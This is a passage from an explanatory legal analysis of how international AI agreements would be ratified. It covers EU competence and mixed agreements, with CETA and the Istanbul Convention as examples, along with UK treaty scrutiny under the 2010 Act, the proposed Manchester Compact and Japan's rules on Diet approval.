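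The convention could still help her indirectly. In 2011 a Slovak environmental group wanted to use a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters to challenge a decision on brown bear hunting. The Court of Justice held that the provision had no direct effect, but that Slovak judges had to interpret their own procedural law, as far as possible, so that the group could sue. Judges applying the AI Act would likewise have to interpret unclear passages in line with the AI Convention.

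### Implementation "exclusively" through EU law

Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's Decision 2026/1080 requires the EU to implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. According to recital 3, this is because the AI Act's harmonised rules already apply directly in every member state. If each of the 27 national parliaments passed its own law to implement the convention, companies would face different versions of duties that the AI Act was supposed to make uniform.

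The Parliament's rapporteurs considered that EU law already gives more protection than the convention requires. Their examples included the impact assessment that public authorities must carry out before using certain high-risk systems, and human oversight, which the AI Act requires for such systems but the convention does not mention explicitly.

That argument is convincing for high-risk systems. For most others, it depends on EU laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation. If a gap appeared on a matter that the AI Act fully harmonises, the EU would have to amend its own legislation, because member states could not fill it.

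The gap is smaller for national security. The AI Act exempts it, so EU law does little to make intelligence services respect the human rights limits that Portugal mentioned. But the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the member states, sets many of the same limits.

The EU attached two declarations to its ratification. One records its choice to apply the convention's main chapters (II to VI) to private companies through the AI Act. This declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, but adds no duties beyond those in the AI Act and the other EU laws.

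The other declaration is about territory. The convention will apply wherever the founding treaties do, which includes Martinique but generally not Greenland.

### Action against a member state

The other parties to the AI Convention will have a claim only against the EU, because no member state is a party. The EU therefore needs a way to make its members comply, and can use the infringement procedure in Article 258 TFEU.

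If a member state never set up a working authority to handle complaints about AI systems, the Commission would first send a letter of formal notice, and then a reasoned opinion with a deadline. If the government still did nothing, the Commission could take the state to the Court of Justice. The first judgment would only establish the breach, and the Commission would have to bring a second case to obtain a fine. The faster route to penalties would not apply, because it covers governments that fail to report how they have put a directive into national law, and the AI Act is a regulation.

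The Commission would normally base such a case on the AI Act, which is far more specific than the convention. But it can rely on a treaty where EU legislation has a gap. In 2004 the Court found that France had breached a Mediterranean pollution treaty by letting a power station discharge fresh water and silt into a saltwater lagoon. The EU had no legislation on that kind of discharge, but the Court ruled on it because EU law already covered most of the treaty's wider field, the protection of water from pollution.

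The Commission can also decide not to sue, and neither a citizen nor a company can force it to.

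## When EU member states must also approve

No national parliament voted on the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe AI Convention, because the EU has the sole power to conclude that treaty. If an agreement let foreign inspectors into an army's data centre, however, the member states would have to join it alongside the EU, and each would have to approve it by its own constitutional procedure. Lawyers call this a mixed agreement. Some treaties have to be mixed, but many are mixed only because the governments in the Council of the EU prefer it.

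### Compulsory and optional mixed agreements

The leading case concerns a trade agreement with Singapore. According to *Opinion 2/15 of the CJEU* (2018), the Commission and the Parliament argued that the EU could conclude it alone, while the Council and 25 member states wanted a mixed agreement. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (2017) found that the EU shared competence with the member states over only a few provisions. These mainly covered investments that give the investor no control of a company and tribunals where investors could sue governments. The EU had exclusive competence over the rest.

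After the Singapore case, many commentators concluded that a single provision under shared competence was enough to make a treaty mixed. The Court rejected that reading less than seven months later, in December 2017, in *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)*. The dispute concerned an international rail convention, which the EU had joined with a declaration that it shared competence with its members. Germany argued that the EU could not take positions on parts of the convention where it had passed no legislation. The Court held that the EU may use a shared power alone if the Council has the necessary majority. It explained that in the Singapore case it had merely noted that no such majority existed.

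| What the treaty covers | Who becomes a party |
|---|---|
| Only matters of exclusive EU competence | The EU |
| Some matters of shared competence | The EU alone or with its member states, as the Council decides |
| Any matter that the member states have kept for themselves | The EU and its member states |

When a treaty covers powers the EU shares with its member states, the Council usually chooses a mixed agreement, which the member states also join. The ministers who vote in the Council have a reason to prefer this, since their own governments would otherwise be left out. The Council may not have a choice when a treaty sets up a special tribunal. The Court said in the Singapore opinion that a treaty cannot take disputes away from national courts without the member states' consent, so an AI treaty that let developers sue governments before such a tribunal could need 27 national approvals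 for that reason alone.

### How far national security reaches

Article 4(2) TEU requires the EU to respect its members' essential state functions, and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". In two judgments on 6 October 2020, the Court held that this does not exempt everything governments do for security from EU law, rejecting a reading that governments have often adopted.

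The first, Privacy International, concerned a British law that let ministers order telecoms companies to send the intelligence agencies bulk data on people's calls and internet use. The United Kingdom argued that Article 4(2) put the law beyond the Court's reach. The Court held that a security purpose alone did not exempt the law. An EU directive governed how telecoms companies handle customer data, so it also covered a law ordering them to pass that data on. The directive did not allow indiscriminate transfers.

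In La Quadrature du Net, which concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data, the Court was less strict. It allowed governments to order general storage while they face a serious and genuine threat to national security, provided the order is temporary and a court or independent body can review it. Neither judgment restricts what a state does with its own equipment. An agency that taps a cable itself, without imposing a duty on any company, remains subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

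By this reasoning, a duty on a commercial developer to report its training runs stays within EU law even if governments want the reports for security reasons. But the AI Act, unlike the telecoms directive, exempts military and national security systems regardless of who runs them, so a private contractor that builds a system only for an army is outside the Act. If the contractor sells the same system to hospitals, the exemption no longer covers the system.

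Article 4(2) matters most for the systems inside that exemption. The EU has a foreign and security policy, so it could probably conclude a broadly worded agreement on military AI. But it could not credibly promise that the Dutch or Polish intelligence service would open its server rooms to inspectors, because it has no power to compel either one.

Governments also defend their powers in their own courts. After the 2020 judgments, the French government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to rule that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État declined in April 2021, but it upheld most of France's data storage on security grounds and reserved the right to put the French constitution ahead of EU law.

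### National security and votes under the AI Convention

In Recital 4 of Decision 2026/1080, the Council of the European Union cites Article 4(2) as one reason for not letting the Commission speak about national security in the AI Convention's Conference of the Parties.

This leaves a gap, because the convention does not exclude national security completely and another party could reasonably raise the subject. If the United Kingdom ratified the convention and raised it, the Commission could not respond. Nor could the 27 member state governments, because they are not parties. Under recital 7, each government may send one representative to accompany the Commission, but only as part of the EU's delegation.

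If the EU fails to obtain its 27 votes under the convention, the member states may still be able to join, but recital 6 would require them to do so "with full respect for the exclusive competence of the Union". They would be using the EU's power with its permission, under Article 2(1) TFEU, so the convention would not become a mixed agreement in the strict sense. The Council of the EU gave such permission in 2019, when it authorised member states to ratify changes to the Council of Europe's data protection convention.

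The distinction would hardly matter to a national parliament, because its government would still need domestic approval before ratifying. But a refusal would do less damage than in an ordinary mixed agreement. The EU would already be a party and the AI Act would already apply in every member state, so if one state didn't ratify, the EU would probably lose a vote but nothing else would be delayed.

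### Approval in Germany, France and Belgium

Article 59(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a federal statute before the country can ratify treaties that regulate the federation's political relations or concern subjects of federal legislation. The specimen agreement would qualify on at least the second ground, because it requires duties for private companies. The Bundestag, the lower house, can pass or reject the bill but cannot change the treaty's text. The Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the 16 federal states, can either block the bill or only object to it, depending on the subject. The Federal President then ratifies the treaty. The statute also gives the treaty the rank of federal law, but a vague duty to set up a reporting system would still need detailed legislation.

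Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can set conditions on the government's approval of an EU agreement. In October 2016 it let the government approve the EU's Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) with Canada, but required that only the parts within EU competence apply before national ratification. The Bundestag approved CETA in December 2022, by 559 votes to 110.

In France, the President ratifies treaties, but Article 53 of the constitution requires parliament to pass an act first for several kinds. These include trade agreements, treaties on international organisation, and treaties that commit state finances or change matters governed by statute. The specimen agreement would need an act because it would change matters governed by statute, and perhaps on other grounds too. If the Constitutional Council finds that a treaty conflicts with the constitution, France must amend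 the constitution before it can ratify. Once in force, a treaty ranks above French statutes under Article 55, provided the other parties also apply it.

The two French chambers can disagree about an agreement for years. The National Assembly approved CETA in July 2019, by 266 votes to 213. The Senate did not vote until March 2024, when it rejected the agreement by 211 votes to 44, over farmers' interests and Canadian meat imports, according to the tax news site VATupdate (2024). The Assembly can normally override the Senate after further readings, but it has not held a final vote on CETA.

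Under Article 167 of Belgium's constitution, the regions and language communities conclude treaties on matters within their own powers. If a treaty also involves federal powers, the federal parliament and each regional or community parliament concerned must approve it before Belgium can ratify it. The number of parliaments can be unclear. foodwatch's *12 EU Member States can still stop CETA* (2021), a briefing by a group campaigning against CETA, counts four, while Verheul and Camilleri (2024), in *Canada and the EU*, refer to five regional governments. An AI treaty would probably need several of these approvals, because the regions run much of Belgium's economic and research policy and the communities run education.

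### CETA, Ukraine and the Istanbul Convention

The Belgian system nearly stopped the EU and Canada from signing CETA. On 14 October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, voted 46 to 16 against letting the federal government sign. Two weeks later it voted 58 to 5 in favour, after negotiators had agreed on added text about how to interpret the agreement and Belgium had promised to ask the Court of Justice about the agreement's investor tribunals. The EU and Canada signed on 30 October, three days late. The Court approved the tribunals in 2019, but Belgium has still not ratified the agreement.

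The European Parliament consented to CETA in February 2017, and most of the agreement has applied provisionally since 21 September that year. Hurrelmann (2023) explains in *The ratification of CETA in EU member states* that the agreement is mixed mostly because of its investment provisions. National votes have often been decided by other issues. Verheul and Camilleri write that the Cypriot parliament rejected CETA by 37 votes to 18 in July 2020, largely because the agreement did not protect the name of halloumi cheese. Greece has a similar complaint about feta.

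Carleton University reports that Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in November 2022, in a case brought by a Green member of parliament, that the country could not constitutionally ratify CETA without first changing its Arbitration Act. The government made the change in 2026, and Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, then challenged the new law. The High Court began hearing her case in October, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP’s challenge to EU-Canada free trade* (2026).

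Eighteen of the 27 member states have ratified CETA, ten years after signing it. CP24's *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (2026) lists the nine that have not: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Hungary's government introduced its bill on 30 November 2026, seven months after an election removed Viktor Orbán, and Ireland expects to ratify soon. Verdragenbank's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)*, the Dutch government's record, gives ratification dates for 17 current members but not for Slovenia. Among those 17, the time from signature to ratification ranged from 130 days for Latvia to almost seven years for Germany.

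The EU has little leverage over member states that have not ratified. Verheul, formerly Canada's chief trade negotiator, and Camilleri point out that member states have no deadline to ratify and that nobody formally coordinates their ratifications. Even encouraging them to ratify can draw objections. An early draft of the statement for the October 2026 EU–Canada summit stressed the importance of ratifying. Several governments, including some that had already ratified, objected that the Commission had no business telling member states what to do, according to Canada's ambassador in CP24's *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026). The final text only expressed respect for the national procedures.

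A parliament's rejection does not by itself end the agreement. In 2016 the Council stated that provisional application would stop if a member state's ratification failed "permanently and definitively" and its government gave formal notice. Cyprus has never given that notice. The Canadian ambassador called such a notice highly unlikely, according to CP24, but each government can still use the possibility to threaten the whole agreement.

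The EU's association agreement with Ukraine came closer to failing. It could apply in full only if all 28 states then in the EU ratified it. Interfax-Ukraine's *Slovak parliament ratifies EU-Ukraine Association Agreement* reports that no member of the Slovak parliament voted against it. The Dutch parliament also approved it, in 2015, but opponents collected enough signatures to force an advisory referendum. On 6 April 2016, 61 per cent voted against the agreement on a turnout of 32 per cent, just above the 30 per cent needed for a valid result.

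The Dutch government then asked the other EU leaders to decide what the agreement meant. They agreed in December 2016 that it did not promise Ukraine EU membership, security guarantees or military aid. The Dutch Senate approved the agreement in May 2017, and it took full effect with its text unchanged on 1 September, almost 17 months after the referendum.

The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, stalled for a different reason. The EU signed it on 13 June 2017, but only for matters it considered exclusively its own. The Council of the EU then waited for "common accord", meaning that the EU would not conclude its own part until every member state had agreed to be bound by the parts within national powers. As of November 2020, six member states had not ratified, according to Agence Europe's *EU can conclude Istanbul Convention without common agreement of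 all Member States*.

The Parliament asked the Court whether the Council could do this. In Opinion 1/19, which BAILII reproduces, the Commission complained that the practice blocked a large number of treaties even when a qualified majority would clearly have supported them. The Council and several governments replied that the convention tied EU and national powers too closely to separate. They argued that if the EU joined without all its members, it could become liable for failures it had no power to prevent.

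The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 176/21* (2021) summarises the Court's answer, a compromise that favoured the Commission. The Council may wait for common accord but may not require it, and a qualified majority can end the wait and force a vote at any time. The EU ratified in June 2023, although the six states still had not.

This result is more relevant to AI than CETA's ten-year delay. CETA and the Ukraine agreement are bilateral. The EU and its members together form one side, so full application depends on all of them. A multilateral treaty can enter into force with whichever parties have ratified it, as the Istanbul Convention did. A mixed AI treaty of this kind could enter into force without approval from Cyprus or Wallonia, unless its drafters required every EU member to ratify it.

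### Whether national votes are worth the delay

The case for mixed agreements rests partly on democratic consent. A national parliament can question the minister who negotiated the treaty, and voters can remove both. National checks can also find problems under national constitutions, which EU institutions do not apply. Three years after the Court of Justice found CETA's tribunals compatible with EU law, the Irish Supreme Court found that Irish law had to change.

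There is also a practical argument for member states to approve a treaty on military AI themselves. Such a treaty would depend on defence ministries and intelligence services that the EU does not run, so the other parties would want promises from the governments that control them. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, those governments could not later excuse a breach by blaming the EU.

However, a mixed agreement lets many institutions block a treaty over something unrelated to its purpose, as in the halloumi vote. Verheul and Camilleri, who favour ratification, attribute most of the remaining CETA delays to domestic politics rather than the agreement's content. Kroet (2026), in *Faster trade-deal ratification gets EU member states’ support, Šefčovič says*, reports that the EU's trade commissioner wants trade deals ratified within a year of signature. All 27 governments broadly support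 faster ratification, though it is harder to support when a particular deal upsets a country's farmers.

The objections to national votes seem stronger for the specimen agreement's notification and reporting duties. Governments would already have voted in the Council, and elected members would have voted in the European Parliament. A company in Lyon would face the same EU rules whether or not the French Senate supported them. Delay is a poor argument against national approval for inspections of military sites, because the EU cannot consent to those on the states' behalf.

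### Splitting, provisional application and joint inspection

One remedy is to split a treaty in two. After the 2017 opinion, the EU divided the Singapore deal into a trade agreement and an investment agreement. The EU concluded the trade agreement alone, and it entered into force in November 2019, while the investment agreement went to the national parliaments. In *The Court's Opinion on the EU-Singapore FTA*, Van der Loo (2017) expected the opinion to make EU trade policy more credible even though the Court had called the original deal mixed. This prediction was largely right because the Court had shown negotiators which parts to separate.

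Negotiators could split an AI agreement in the same way. An EU treaty would cover civilian notification, incident reports and export licences, and a separate treaty among states would cover military systems. This would protect the civilian rules from a veto, but governments might never finish the military treaty. The split would also work badly in a data centre that serves both an army and commercial customers, because an inspector allowed to look only at civilian computing would have to trust someone else's account of which chips were doing civilian work.

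Provisional application keeps a single treaty but lets the EU's part take effect before all the member states have ratified. It has worked well for trade with Canada, but the contested parts of that agreement are still waiting. *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (HillNotes, Canada's Library of Parliament, 2025) lists investment protection and the tribunals among these. In an AI agreement, access to military and intelligence sites would have to wait, possibly for a decade. Member states could apply that part provisionally themselves if their constitutions allowed it, but a government that still needed a parliamentary vote would probably not admit inspectors before that vote.

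Nuclear inspections are a third model. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), a separate legal body with the same members as the EU, has its own inspectors who check civil nuclear material. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons also had to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1973 Euratom, the IAEA and seven such states signed one agreement to combine the two systems, and later EU members without nuclear weapons joined it. France and the United Kingdom, which had nuclear weapons, made separate agreements.

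Plant operators report their nuclear material to Euratom, which keeps the accounts, inspects the sites and reports to the IAEA. The IAEA checks Euratom's work with its own inspections and measurements. The states are parties to the safeguards agreement because they promised not to build nuclear weapons, and Euratom could not make that promise for them.

The agreement also allows a state to withdraw material from inspection for a permitted military purpose, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must arrange this with the IAEA and keep it informed of the total quantity withdrawn.

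Joint inspection fits an AI agreement on military or intelligence systems best, mainly because of shared data centres. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. If EU law gave it the powers, it could also collect developers' reports and inspect commercial sites, while international inspectors checked its work. Each government would be a party and would handle access to its own military sites. A government that moved chips from commercial to military use would declare how many, but would not have to reveal what they were computing. The comparison with uranium is imperfect because inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, whereas the same chip can switch from a hospital's work to an army's within minutes.

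Drafters should not copy the nuclear model's approval rule. Under Article 102 of the Euratom Treaty, an agreement that includes member states cannot take effect until each of those states has completed its domestic procedures. The 1973 agreement took almost four years to enter into force, and a 1998 protocol that strengthened the inspections took more than five. The EU's founding treaties have no such rule for other subjects, and the Court refused to let the Council create one in practice. An AI agreement could therefore bind the EU first and each member state as it ratified. Until a state ratified, its military systems would remain outside the agreement, so the other parties might insist on waiting for the few members with the largest military AI programmes to ratify.

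## The United Kingdom: 21 sitting days, then an Act of Parliament

Since it left the EU in 2020, the United Kingdom has approved all its treaties by its own procedure. Ministers negotiate, sign and ratify them under the royal prerogative, the powers of the Crown that ministers can use without a statute. Parliament does not have to vote for a treaty, but it has a limited time to object. If the treaty requires a change in domestic law, Parliament has to make that change.

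### Sections 20 to 25 of the 2010 Act

Parliament's chance to object to a treaty used to depend on a custom, the Ponsonby rule, which the Foreign Office minister Arthur Ponsonby announced in 1924. Part 2 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* made it law. Under section 20, a minister must publish the treaty and lay a copy before Parliament. Section 24 requires the minister to include a memorandum explaining what the treaty does and why the government wants to ratify it. The government can ratify once 21 sitting days have passed, unless the House of Commons or the House of Lords has resolved that it should not.

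A Commons resolution stops ratification, at least temporarily. If the government still wants to ratify, a minister lays a statement explaining why, and another 21 sitting days begin. This process can repeat, so MPs can block a treaty indefinitely if they win a vote in every new period. If only the Lords object, the government can ratify as soon as a minister lays a statement of reasons.

Only days on which both Houses sit count towards the 21. Jill Barrett, a former Foreign Office lawyer who led the government's work on this part of the Act, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee's *Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025) that the period always lasts at least five calendar weeks and can last several months if it spans a recess. If a minister lays the specimen agreement on Monday 11 January 2027 and both Houses sit every Monday to Thursday, the count starts on the Tuesday and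 reaches 21 on 16 February, 36 days after laying. A week's recess in February would move the end to 23 February. If the minister laid it on the last day before the summer recess, the period would probably run until late October, because the Houses usually sit for only about two weeks between late July and mid-October.

Ministers can extend the first period repeatedly, by up to 21 sitting days each time (section 21). They can also skip the whole procedure if a minister thinks that a treaty should "exceptionally" be ratified without it (section 22), a term the Act does not define. The minister must still lay the text and an explanation before Parliament, either ahead of ratification or as soon as practicable afterwards. Ministers cannot use section 22 once either House has resolved against the treaty, but neither House can pass such a resolution during a recess. The government used section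 22 during a recess in 2025 for an agreement with France on small-boat crossings. Chapman (2025), a Foreign Office minister, told the chair of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the government decided on the procedure only after signing. The government could plausibly use section 22 for an urgent agreement to halt a dangerous training run.

### Agreements that Parliament never sees

Section 25 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law. Section 20 applies only if the treaty needs ratification or a similar formal step. Even an important AI agreement therefore falls outside section 20 if it is not binding or does not need such a step.

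| Form of the agreement | What the 2010 Act requires |
|---|---|
| Treaty that needs ratification | Laying and 21 sitting days |
| Treaty that binds on signature | Nothing |
| Decision of a body set up by a treaty | Nothing, unless it amends the treaty and the amendment needs ratification |
| Memorandum of understanding | Nothing, because it is not legally binding |

Section 23 also exempts some tax treaties, and treaties that the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or an overseas territory make with the UK government's authority.

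If the specimen agreement let a conference of its parties change the compute threshold by a simple decision, Parliament might examine only the original threshold. Drafters could avoid this by making each new threshold an amendment that needs ratification, but then every update would take months.

Ministers can often choose between a treaty and a memorandum. Lord Goldsmith, a former attorney general who chaired the International Agreements Committee until January 2026, complained about this in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). The plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, for example, began as a non-binding arrangement and later became a treaty. Barrett told the committee that in her experience British officials did not choose memorandums to avoid Parliament, partly because Parliament's scrutiny of treaties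 was so light that there was little to avoid.

Nobody seems to know how many of these arrangements exist. Chapman said in the same debate that she did not know how many she had signed. She described them as mostly uncontentious and said they can contain important policy but are not supposed to make new policy.

### No treaty blocked

The Commons has never used its power to delay ratification, and the Lords have objected once, according to *Treaty scrutiny* (Goldsmith, 2025). The Lords objected to the Rwanda treaty in January 2024, but the government ratified it that April. No treaty has failed under the 2010 Act.

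The simplest explanation is that most governments have a Commons majority and would win the vote. But MPs may not get a vote, because the Act does not guarantee a debate and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. In 2025 the opposition asked for a Commons debate on the treaty handing the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, and the government refused. In the 2026 debate Lord Callanan, speaking for the opposition, pointed out that the original Ponsonby rule had promised time for a debate if an opposition party formally asked for one. A minister had repeated the promise in January 2010, while Parliament was considering the Act. When asked whether the government still considered itself bound by that promise, Chapman said only that she did not know why the Chagos debate had not happened.

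Callanan called the Commons power "in essence, worthless" without a debate. This is slightly overstated, since the opposition chooses the subject on about 20 days in a session and could use one to oppose a treaty. But that day would have to fall within the 21 sitting days, and the government decides when the opposition gets its days.

The committee's other main complaint is that it has too little time. Its members and staff have to find experts, take evidence and write a report early enough for a debate before the period ends. They had just over three weeks for the Chagos treaty, after ministers refused an extension. One member admitted, "with some shame", that the committee had recently reported on an agreement without taking any evidence. Parliament typically gets three or four months for free trade agreements, because ministers have promised to share the text before they lay it. The promise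 does not cover other subjects, so it would not give Parliament extra time for an AI treaty.

Some critics want Parliament to have a binding vote on treaties. In January 2024 the Commons committee on constitutional affairs concluded that no treaty should be ratified or enter into force until Parliament had had the chance to approve it expressly, according to 6 Pump Court's *Jill Barrett’s witness evidence cited in ‘Parliamentary Scrutiny of International Agreements’* (2024). A briefing from the trade research centre CITP proposes a Commons vote on significant treaties only, with a committee in each House to identify them. Barrett recalled that Jack Straw, the minister in charge of the bill that became the Act, first considered votes on all treaties, but that Parliament showed little interest in them in 2009 and the ministers who managed its timetable objected.

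Successive governments have defended the Act by arguing that ministers need room to negotiate and move quickly, and that the country should speak with one voice. Catherine West, then the minister for treaty policy, told the House of Lords International Agreements Committee in June 2025 that other countries with similar parliaments allow about 15 to 21 days. Lord Hannay, a committee member, replied that Australia and Canada had copied the British rule, which made the comparison circular. Ministers also say that Parliament can examine a treaty again when it passes the laws that implement it. Goldsmith answers that many treaties need no legislation, and that the government has already settled the policy by the time a bill arrives. Chapman agreed in 2026 that implementing legislation does not replace scrutiny of the treaty.

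The government has made some concessions on procedure. In a letter to the committee, Chapman (2026) rejected a presumption that the committee should get an extra 21 sitting days whenever it asks, but promised that ministers would give reasons for refusing. Barrett's impression was that ministers had granted most requests. For example, they granted an extension for the 100-year partnership treaty with Ukraine, which gave Parliament time to hold a debate.

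### Why the specimen agreement would need an Act

Parliament has much more power over the laws that a treaty requires. The United Kingdom is a dualist state, and two court cases show what that means for ministers.

In October 1985 the International Tin Council ran out of money. The United Kingdom and other governments had set it up by treaty to keep the price of tin stable by buying and selling the metal. It owed banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds, and they sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the creditors. English law treated the council as a separate legal person, responsible for its own debts. Even if the treaty made the members liable for those debts, an English court could not enforce that, because Parliament had never made the treaty part of domestic law. Lord Oliver explained that the prerogative lets ministers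 make treaties, but does not let them change the law, or give people rights or take them away, without Parliament.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle to leaving a treaty in Miller, the 2017 case about Brexit. It ruled by eight votes to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament to give notice that the country was leaving the EU, and could not use the prerogative. Parliament had made EU law a source of domestic law in 1972, so withdrawal would remove rights that people could enforce in British courts. Ministers can still leave most treaties without asking Parliament. If an Act set out the specimen agreement's duties in full, for example, leaving the agreement would not normally change those duties, and developers would have to keep notifying until Parliament repealed the Act.

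Under the 2010 Act alone, ministers could ratify the specimen agreement about five weeks after laying it before Parliament. The United Kingdom would then owe the other parties notifications, incident reports and inspections, but a developer in London could lawfully withhold the information and refuse to admit inspectors. To avoid this, the government normally has Parliament pass the necessary legislation before it ratifies, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

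A convention to set up a claims commission for Ukraine is going through this process now. The UK signed it on 16 December 2025. In February 2026 the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty said the government expected to lay it before Parliament in that session, with further domestic steps to follow, according to Parallel Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026). By October the government expected to ratify it in spring 2027, subject to domestic implementation and scrutiny under the 2010 Act, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026). The 21 sitting days would be a very small part of the at least 14 months between signature and ratification.

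Opponents also have more power over a bill than over the treaty. MPs and peers can amend the bill but not the treaty, and the Lords can delay most bills for about a year. Callanan said in the 2026 debate that the opposition was trying to deny the government the legislation it needed for a treaty, evidently the Chagos treaty.

Ministers can shorten this stage if Parliament gives them powers in advance. The government's *European Partnership Bill* would let them use regulations to implement certain agreements with the EU, including ones on food safety and emissions trading. Each agreement must first complete the procedure in the 2010 Act. A similar bill for AI treaties would give Parliament less control, since regulations usually get much less scrutiny than bills. Ministers would probably still want an explicit Act for something as intrusive as foreign inspections.

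### Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

The devolved governments have no veto over treaties, because the UK government is responsible for foreign affairs. They can implement treaties within their own powers, and UK ministers can order the Scottish government to act if it fails to meet an international obligation. By convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the legislature concerned. The Supreme Court held unanimously in Miller that courts cannot enforce this convention.

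Devolution would matter more for the Council of Europe AI Convention than for most of the specimen agreement. Export control and national security are UK matters, but the convention covers public authorities, and the devolved governments run hospitals and schools. The Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, argued that devolved legislatures should receive the same treaty information as Westminster, at the same time, when a treaty involves their powers. Lord German said in the 2026 debate that the 21 sitting days are over by the time a devolved committee has met and replied. Chapman accepted this was a problem and promised guidance encouraging departments to explain a treaty's effects on devolved functions.

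### The Council of Europe AI Convention

The Law Gazette reported that Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Twenty-seven months later, the UK has not ratified it. Ministers do not appear to have laid it before Parliament, so the 21 sitting days have apparently not started.

The government has not said publicly what it is waiting for. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in June 2026 when the UK would ratify the convention and how it would implement it. He quoted the government's earlier statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. The minister's reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave no date. She said the convention is flexible, creates no new human rights obligations and lets states rely on sector-by-sector regulation, which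 the UK already uses for AI.

If she was right, the delay is hard to explain. The UK would need no new legislation, so the government could lay the text before Parliament in January and ratify in February. The government would also have to choose how the convention applies to private companies, and the 2010 Act gives Parliament no separate vote on that choice.

The earlier promise to enhance existing laws suggests that officials saw gaps in them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulators. It concluded that some people harmed by AI systems would be unable to get redress. Access to remedies is one of the convention's main requirements. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. If the government ratified the convention on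 the basis of existing law, it would have to explain why it thought the committee was wrong.

The minister gave this answer under the previous administration, about a month before Andy Burnham became prime minister. Burnham has since focused on a new agreement.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies that the UK will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

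- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not specify a legal form, and "compact" could mean either a treaty or a declaration. A declaration seems much more likely, because G20 summits normally end in declarations and the group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its members also include the United States, China and Russia, and getting all of them to ratify a treaty would be slow.

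As a declaration like the Paris Call, the compact would not need Parliament's approval, and the 2010 Act would not apply. Burnham could agree to it at the summit, presumably after discussion in the new Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Ministers would be expected to tell Parliament, probably in a statement, and MPs could question them, but neither House could stop the government from joining.

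A treaty with the same four aims would have to go before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the Commons could in theory block it. It would almost certainly need an Act as well. If the treaty required developers to report incidents and admit independent experts, ministers could not use the prerogative to impose those duties, for the reason Lord Oliver gave in the Tin Council case. The first and last aims are too vague to enforce, so negotiators would have to turn them into specific duties before anyone could draft a bill.

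Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill. That order works for a treaty if "agreement" means signature, because Parliament could pass the bill between signature and ratification. A declaration would not oblige the government under international law to introduce the bill. Ministers could reduce the delay by drafting the bill during the negotiations, and publishing the draft would show the other G20 governments what Britain was prepared to require of its own developers.

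## Japan and South Korea: which agreements need a parliamentary vote

In Japan and South Korea, parliament must approve certain kinds of treaty before the government can ratify them, unlike in Britain, where Parliament can only object. The Japanese and South Korean constitutions do not clearly define those kinds, and both governments make many agreements without a vote.

### The three categories in Japan

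Under Article 73(3) of Japan's constitution, the Cabinet concludes treaties but must get the approval of the Diet, the two-chamber parliament, beforehand or, depending on the circumstances, afterwards (official English text in Japanese Law Translation, *The Constitution of Japan*, 1946). Neither the constitution nor any statute defines which agreements count as treaties for this purpose.

The drafters of Japan's constitution deliberately left open which treaties needed the Diet's approval, according to Ebara's *A Study on the Origins of the Government's Opinion*. The Foreign Ministry wanted the constitution to limit the kinds of treaty that needed approval, but in April 1946, after talks with the American occupation authorities, Japanese officials decided to leave the matter to practice. The ministry then considered a statute, but someone wrote in the margin of a June 1946 draft that this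 would be unconstitutional because it would restrict a power the constitution gave the Diet.

Practice took a long time to settle. In 1950 the head of the ministry's treaty bureau told the Diet that Article 73(3) covered international agreements in a very broad sense, and that minor ones could get their approval afterwards. The government later moved to a narrower reading, which Foreign Minister Ohira Masayoshi set out for the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee had asked the ministry to review how it handled agreements made by exchanging notes. Under Ohira's statement of 20 February 1974, three kinds of agreement need approval:

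- those that involve matters of law, because Japan would have to pass new legislation or keep existing legislation in place;
- those that commit Japan to spend more than its budget or statutes already allow;
- those that are politically important because they set the basic legal relations between Japan and another country, or between states generally, and that therefore need ratification to enter into force.

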